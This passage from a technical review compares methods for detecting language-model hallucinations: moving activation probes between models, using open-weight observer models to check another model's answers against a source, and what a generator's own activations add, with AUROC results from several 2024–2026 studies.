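3. A shared vision transformer, the backbone, processes the result and returns a score.

To add a new model, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained everything on two other models, froze the backbone and trained only a new adapter. The adapter needs labelled answers from the new model. This beat the best ordinary probe or confidence score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Here are the average AUROCs over five datasets:

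| New model | Best ordinary probe | ACT-ViT trained only on the new model | Frozen backbone, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.890 | 0.894 |

The frozen backbone scores 0.021 higher than ordinary probes on average, but only 0.003 higher than the same architecture trained from scratch on the new model. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using many layers and tokens rather than from what the backbone learned on other models. An adapter trained on labels can also learn part of the task, and repeating the test with a frozen backbone of random weights would show how much.

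Transfer should help most when labels are scarce. On Mistral-7B and HotpotQA, ACT-ViT needed about 1,000 labelled answers to beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000. But its backbone had already been trained on Mistral's answers to other datasets, so the reduction in labels may be smaller for a model not included in its training.

A probe moved to an unrelated model still needs a translation between the two models' activations, even if those activations have the same shape. In *ActMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) compress the activations for every answer to a 12 × 32 × 128 grid, whatever the model. Within a model, their detector matches ACT-ViT, averaging 0.825 against 0.823. But they form the 128 columns by averaging neighbouring entries of each activation, and neighbouring entries in one model don't correspond to those in another. They report near-chance results among their transfer tests,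 which cover changes of dataset and task as well as model.

### What each method needs from the new model

| Method | Data from the new model | What the researcher trains for it |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Labelled answers | The whole probe |
| ACT-ViT | Labelled answers | An adapter |
| Ridge mapping | Unlabelled responses paired with the old model's | A matrix |
| Anchors | Activations for a few hundred shared texts | Nothing |

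Anchors are the easiest method to try, and using more of them doesn't seem to help, since results on trivia changed little between 100 and 400 anchors. If paired responses are available, the ridge mapping has better results on hallucination itself. ACT-ViT makes sense mainly for a team that monitors many models and has some labels for each. If thousands of labelled answers from the new model are available, refitting an ordinary probe is simpler than any of these methods.

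Every transfer method still needs some labeled answers, because nothing else reliably reveals a failed transfer. With 50 hallucinations and 50 correct answers, the standard error for a probe at chance is about 0.06, so the test can distinguish a probe that scores 0.75 from one that has failed, but not from one that scores 0.82. The same answers can be used to set a rough threshold and to compare the probe with the new model's own confidence score. That score needs no labels or translation, so a transferred probe that can't beat it isn't worth using.

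## Using one model to check another model's answers

Moving a probe to a new model requires that model's activations, which companies don't release for closed models. Because they do release the text a closed model generates, a team can keep its probe on an open-weight observer model and run the finished answers through that model.

Suppose a company's chatbot uses a closed model to answer questions about refunds. The observer model processes the refund policy, the customer's question and the chatbot's answer as one piece of text, without generating any text. A probe trained on the observer's activations for other labelled answers then estimates the probability that the chatbot's answer is unsupported.

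The probe always uses the observer's activations, so this kind of "cross-model generalisation" doesn't require translating activations between models. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) points out that if the observer and the generator are the same model, processing the text again reproduces the activations from when the model wrote it. A different observer has only its own activations, and the question is how much accuracy the probe loses as a result.

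### Five models checking one another

Obeso and colleagues tested probes on five instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a LoRA probe for each model on that model's own long answers, with labels for individual names, dates and citations, and then used it to score the answers of all five. Losses on other models' text were typically 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The source of the training text also made little difference. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

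Larger observers did better on every model's text. But Obeso and colleagues note that with the same LoRA settings, a larger model also gets more adapter parameters, which may explain part of the advantage. Their plain linear probes have no adapters, and on long answers the probe on the 70B Llama scored 0.867, against 0.854 for the one on the 8B. But each of those probes scored its own model's text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observer either.

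Larger generators were also harder for every observer to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states true facts that a smaller observer never learned, so the probe can't identify them as true. This is plausible, but noisy labels could produce the same pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet assigned the labels, and in a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A more accurate generator produces more correct items for the labeller to flag by mistake, which lowers every observer's measured score.

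### Checking an answer against a source

Rathmayr and colleagues studied the easier task of checking whether a supplied text supports the answer. They used four observers and the RAGTruth dataset, with 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing, from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the source, question and answer through the observer once, as plain text.
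2. Take the activations at one layer just past the middle, and average them over the answer's tokens. The source comes before the answer, so its activations are the same whether the answer is faithful or not.
3. Rescale the averages and compress them to 512 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Fit logistic regression.

The first three score columns below come from cross-validation on 5,000 training answers and aren't comparable with the last two, which come from the test set.

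| Observer | Second-last token | Average, last layer | Average, middle layer | Test, full width | Test, 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.632 | 0.668 | 0.733 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.655 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.894 |

Averaging helps because an unsupported claim can occur anywhere in a long answer. (They searched only the upper half of each network, so an even earlier layer might work better.)

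The last two columns would lead to opposite choices of observer. At full width the 3B model is the best by 0.041, but after compression to 512 numbers it is the worst by 0.005. The full-width probes had nearly memorised their training answers, and the wider models gave them more room to do so. Stronger regularisation works as well as compression. With a tuned penalty, full-width probes scored 0.886 to 0.900. Without compression or stronger regularisation, small observers would appear much better, although the four are nearly equal.

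Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because they were trained on 15,090 labels, while the prompted models were given no labeled examples. The study also tried only one prompt, without tuning it, and Llama's below-chance score of 0.418 suggests that the prompt suited it badly.

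*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison on the same dataset by also fine-tuning the observer to give the verdict itself.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted without training | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B, best probe | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
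| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted without training | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |

A probe clearly beats prompting the same small model without training. With this many labels, however, fine-tuning that model works even better, and a stronger model without task-specific training does about as well as the probe.

Some of the signal for detecting hallucinations is available without an observer model. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) trained a small recurrent network on RAGTruth using only text features, such as whether each word occurs in the source. It scored 0.832 at marking individual hallucinated words, which is a different task from scoring whole answers. A fuller version, which adds outputs from two other language models, lost less than 4% of its AUROC on generators it hadn't trained on, so a detector can evidently work across generators without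 using activations.

Other groups besides Obeso and colleagues probed a separate model before Rathmayr and colleagues did. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, used internal signals from Qwen3-0.6B to check GPT-4.1-mini's answers about financial reports. Their F1 was 0.754, compared with 0.747 on Qwen's own answers. Singh and colleagues published their comparison of seven observers earlier in 2026, and *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the general idea to work by Sriramanan and colleagues in 2024. Rathmayr and colleagues add a simple recipe and careful tests of what happens when the generator changes.

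### Generators that rarely hallucinate

In those tests, leaving a generator out of the training data changed the average AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.004. The quoted loss of about 0.02 is an upper bound that allows for uncertainty. These results are good evidence that one probe can work for several generators, although all six generators date from 2023 and newer models may make different errors.

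With the 14B observer, AUROC still varied between generators, from 0.811 on GPT-4 to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B, with an average of 0.857. The pooled AUROC of 0.894 is higher because it also includes comparisons between answers from different generators. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a probe can rank many of those pairs correctly just by detecting which model wrote the text.

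F1 dropped much more, from 0.763 overall to about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most of this drop would occur even if the probe were equally good on every generator. Suppose it flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of sound ones:

| Per 1,000 answers | Half hallucinated | 10% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Sound answers flagged | 100 | 180 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 31% |
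| F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Anyone checking a strong closed model can expect results like those in the right-hand column, or a continuation of the trend across the columns. Averaging the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a detector that marks unsupported passages, raised F1 on the two GPT models' answers to between 0.56 and 0.58. That may be high enough for choosing answers for a person to review, but it is too low for blocking answers automatically.

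### Finding where a hallucination starts

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, argue that an observer model can match or even outperform the generator's own activations. They tried to find the token at which a hallucination starts, using activations from five attention and five MLP blocks. Their measure, PR-AUC, summarises the share of flagged tokens that are real starts as the threshold loosens. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of all tokens that are starts.

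On text by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a classifier on the generator's own activations scored 0.362 and one on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.471. But Gemma is the more capable model, so they also ran a test with the smaller model as observer. SmolLM2 processed answers by Mistral-7B, and they compared five classifiers:

| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2 as observer |
|---|---|---|
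| Small neural network | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A BiLSTM processes the tokens in both directions, and a CRF keeps the sequence of labels consistent, so that a token can't be labeled as continuing a hallucination that hasn't started. The observer outscores Mistral only with the CRF. Its best score is 0.021 higher than Mistral's best, measured with one random seed on a test set with only 57 hallucination starts.

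The choice of layers could easily account for a gap of that size. Gupta and Buscaldi selected the layers where hallucinated and factual text differed most. When they later tried one random set of layers on SmolLM2's own text, the small neural network's score rose from 0.330 to 0.380. A better set of layers might therefore put Mistral back in the lead. The study gives a reason to test an observer even when the generator's activations are available, but its result is tentative, as the "may" in its title suggests.

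### What the generator's own activations add

A generator's activations could contain information that no other model can recover from the text, such as whether the generator retrieved a stored fact or guessed. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, call this privileged knowledge. They trained probes on activations from the end of a question, before any answer existed, to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. The activations came from either the target or another model.

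The main targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In a version that added Qwen3-32B, a probe on the target itself scored from 0.014 lower to 0.021 higher than the best probe on another model, across three factual datasets. A probe on another model can therefore predict an error before the target writes anything, if someone has labelled enough of the target's past answers to train it.

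Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this near-tie hid a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could do well by predicting whether the observer would answer correctly. They therefore scored the same trained probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own probe did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and its lead grew with layer depth, as one would expect if the lead came from retrieving stored facts. It had no advantage in maths.

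The restricted test shows that some privileged knowledge exists, but it exaggerates its practical value. On those questions the observer model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any signal of the observer's own correctness lowers its probe's score. Both probes also scored poorly. On TriviaQA, the reported differences imply that the three main targets' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57, averaged over layers.

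Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with fine-tuned judges. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, they trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to general-knowledge questions were correct. When shown the answers, Qwen judged the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knows more of the facts. When the answers were hidden, both models predicted whether Llama was correct with about 78% accuracy. Llama gets about 78% of these questions right, so always predicting success would be as accurate. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless treat the result as evidence against self-knowledge.

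*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* reported an earlier case in 2024, in which Mistral-7B was better at judging Llama-2-7B's answers than Llama-2-7B was. The paper also found that a classifier on general-purpose sentence embeddings was competitive with a probe on the model's frozen activations, which is a more worrying result for probes.

Activations may add little to a detector that is already good without them. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added activations to a strong baseline built from output-side information, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. When Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer questions about supplied passages, probes on its activations reached at most 0.784, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had only the text, reached 0.846. A detector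 that checks an answer against a source seems to lose little by not having access to the generator.

### When the choice of observer matters

When the source is in the prompt, the observer can check the answer against it. For example, if a chatbot promises refunds for 60 days and the policy in the prompt allows 30, the observer only has to compare the two. Without the policy, it would need to have learned the company's rules in training. An observer that never learned a fact can at best detect that a question is obscure or an answer unusual, and one that learned the same falsehood as the generator may fail to flag it. Models from the same developer share more of their wrong answers, so an observer from another family is probably safer for checking facts.

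For source checking on familiar data, the choice of observer model matters little. The four observers tested by Rathmayr and colleagues scored within 0.015 of each other, and the smallest took 60 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre graphics card, against 198 for the largest. In the study by Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B came within 0.012 of the best of seven observers. Their method also uses word overlap and a separate hallucination detector, which are the same for every observer and probably narrow the differences. When the differences are this small, implementation matters more than the choice of model. A mismatch in numeric precision lowers performance more than picking the worst of the four observers does.

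The choice of observer matters more when probes are tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, even when a source is available. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without retraining, the gap between the best and worst observers grew to 0.106 on question answering and 0.122 on dialogue. Specialist knowledge may also matter. Singh and colleagues' seven observers all scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval, but their scores on medical answers ranged from 0.952 for Pythia-1.4B to 0.990 for Qwen2.5-7B.

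A team that checks answers against its own documents can therefore start with a 3B observer and focus on collecting labels from those documents. For facts without a source, it should use the most knowledgeable observer it can run, and test it on labelled answers from the generator it will check. The test should include many correct answers about obscure subjects, because a less knowledgeable observer is most likely to wrongly flag those.
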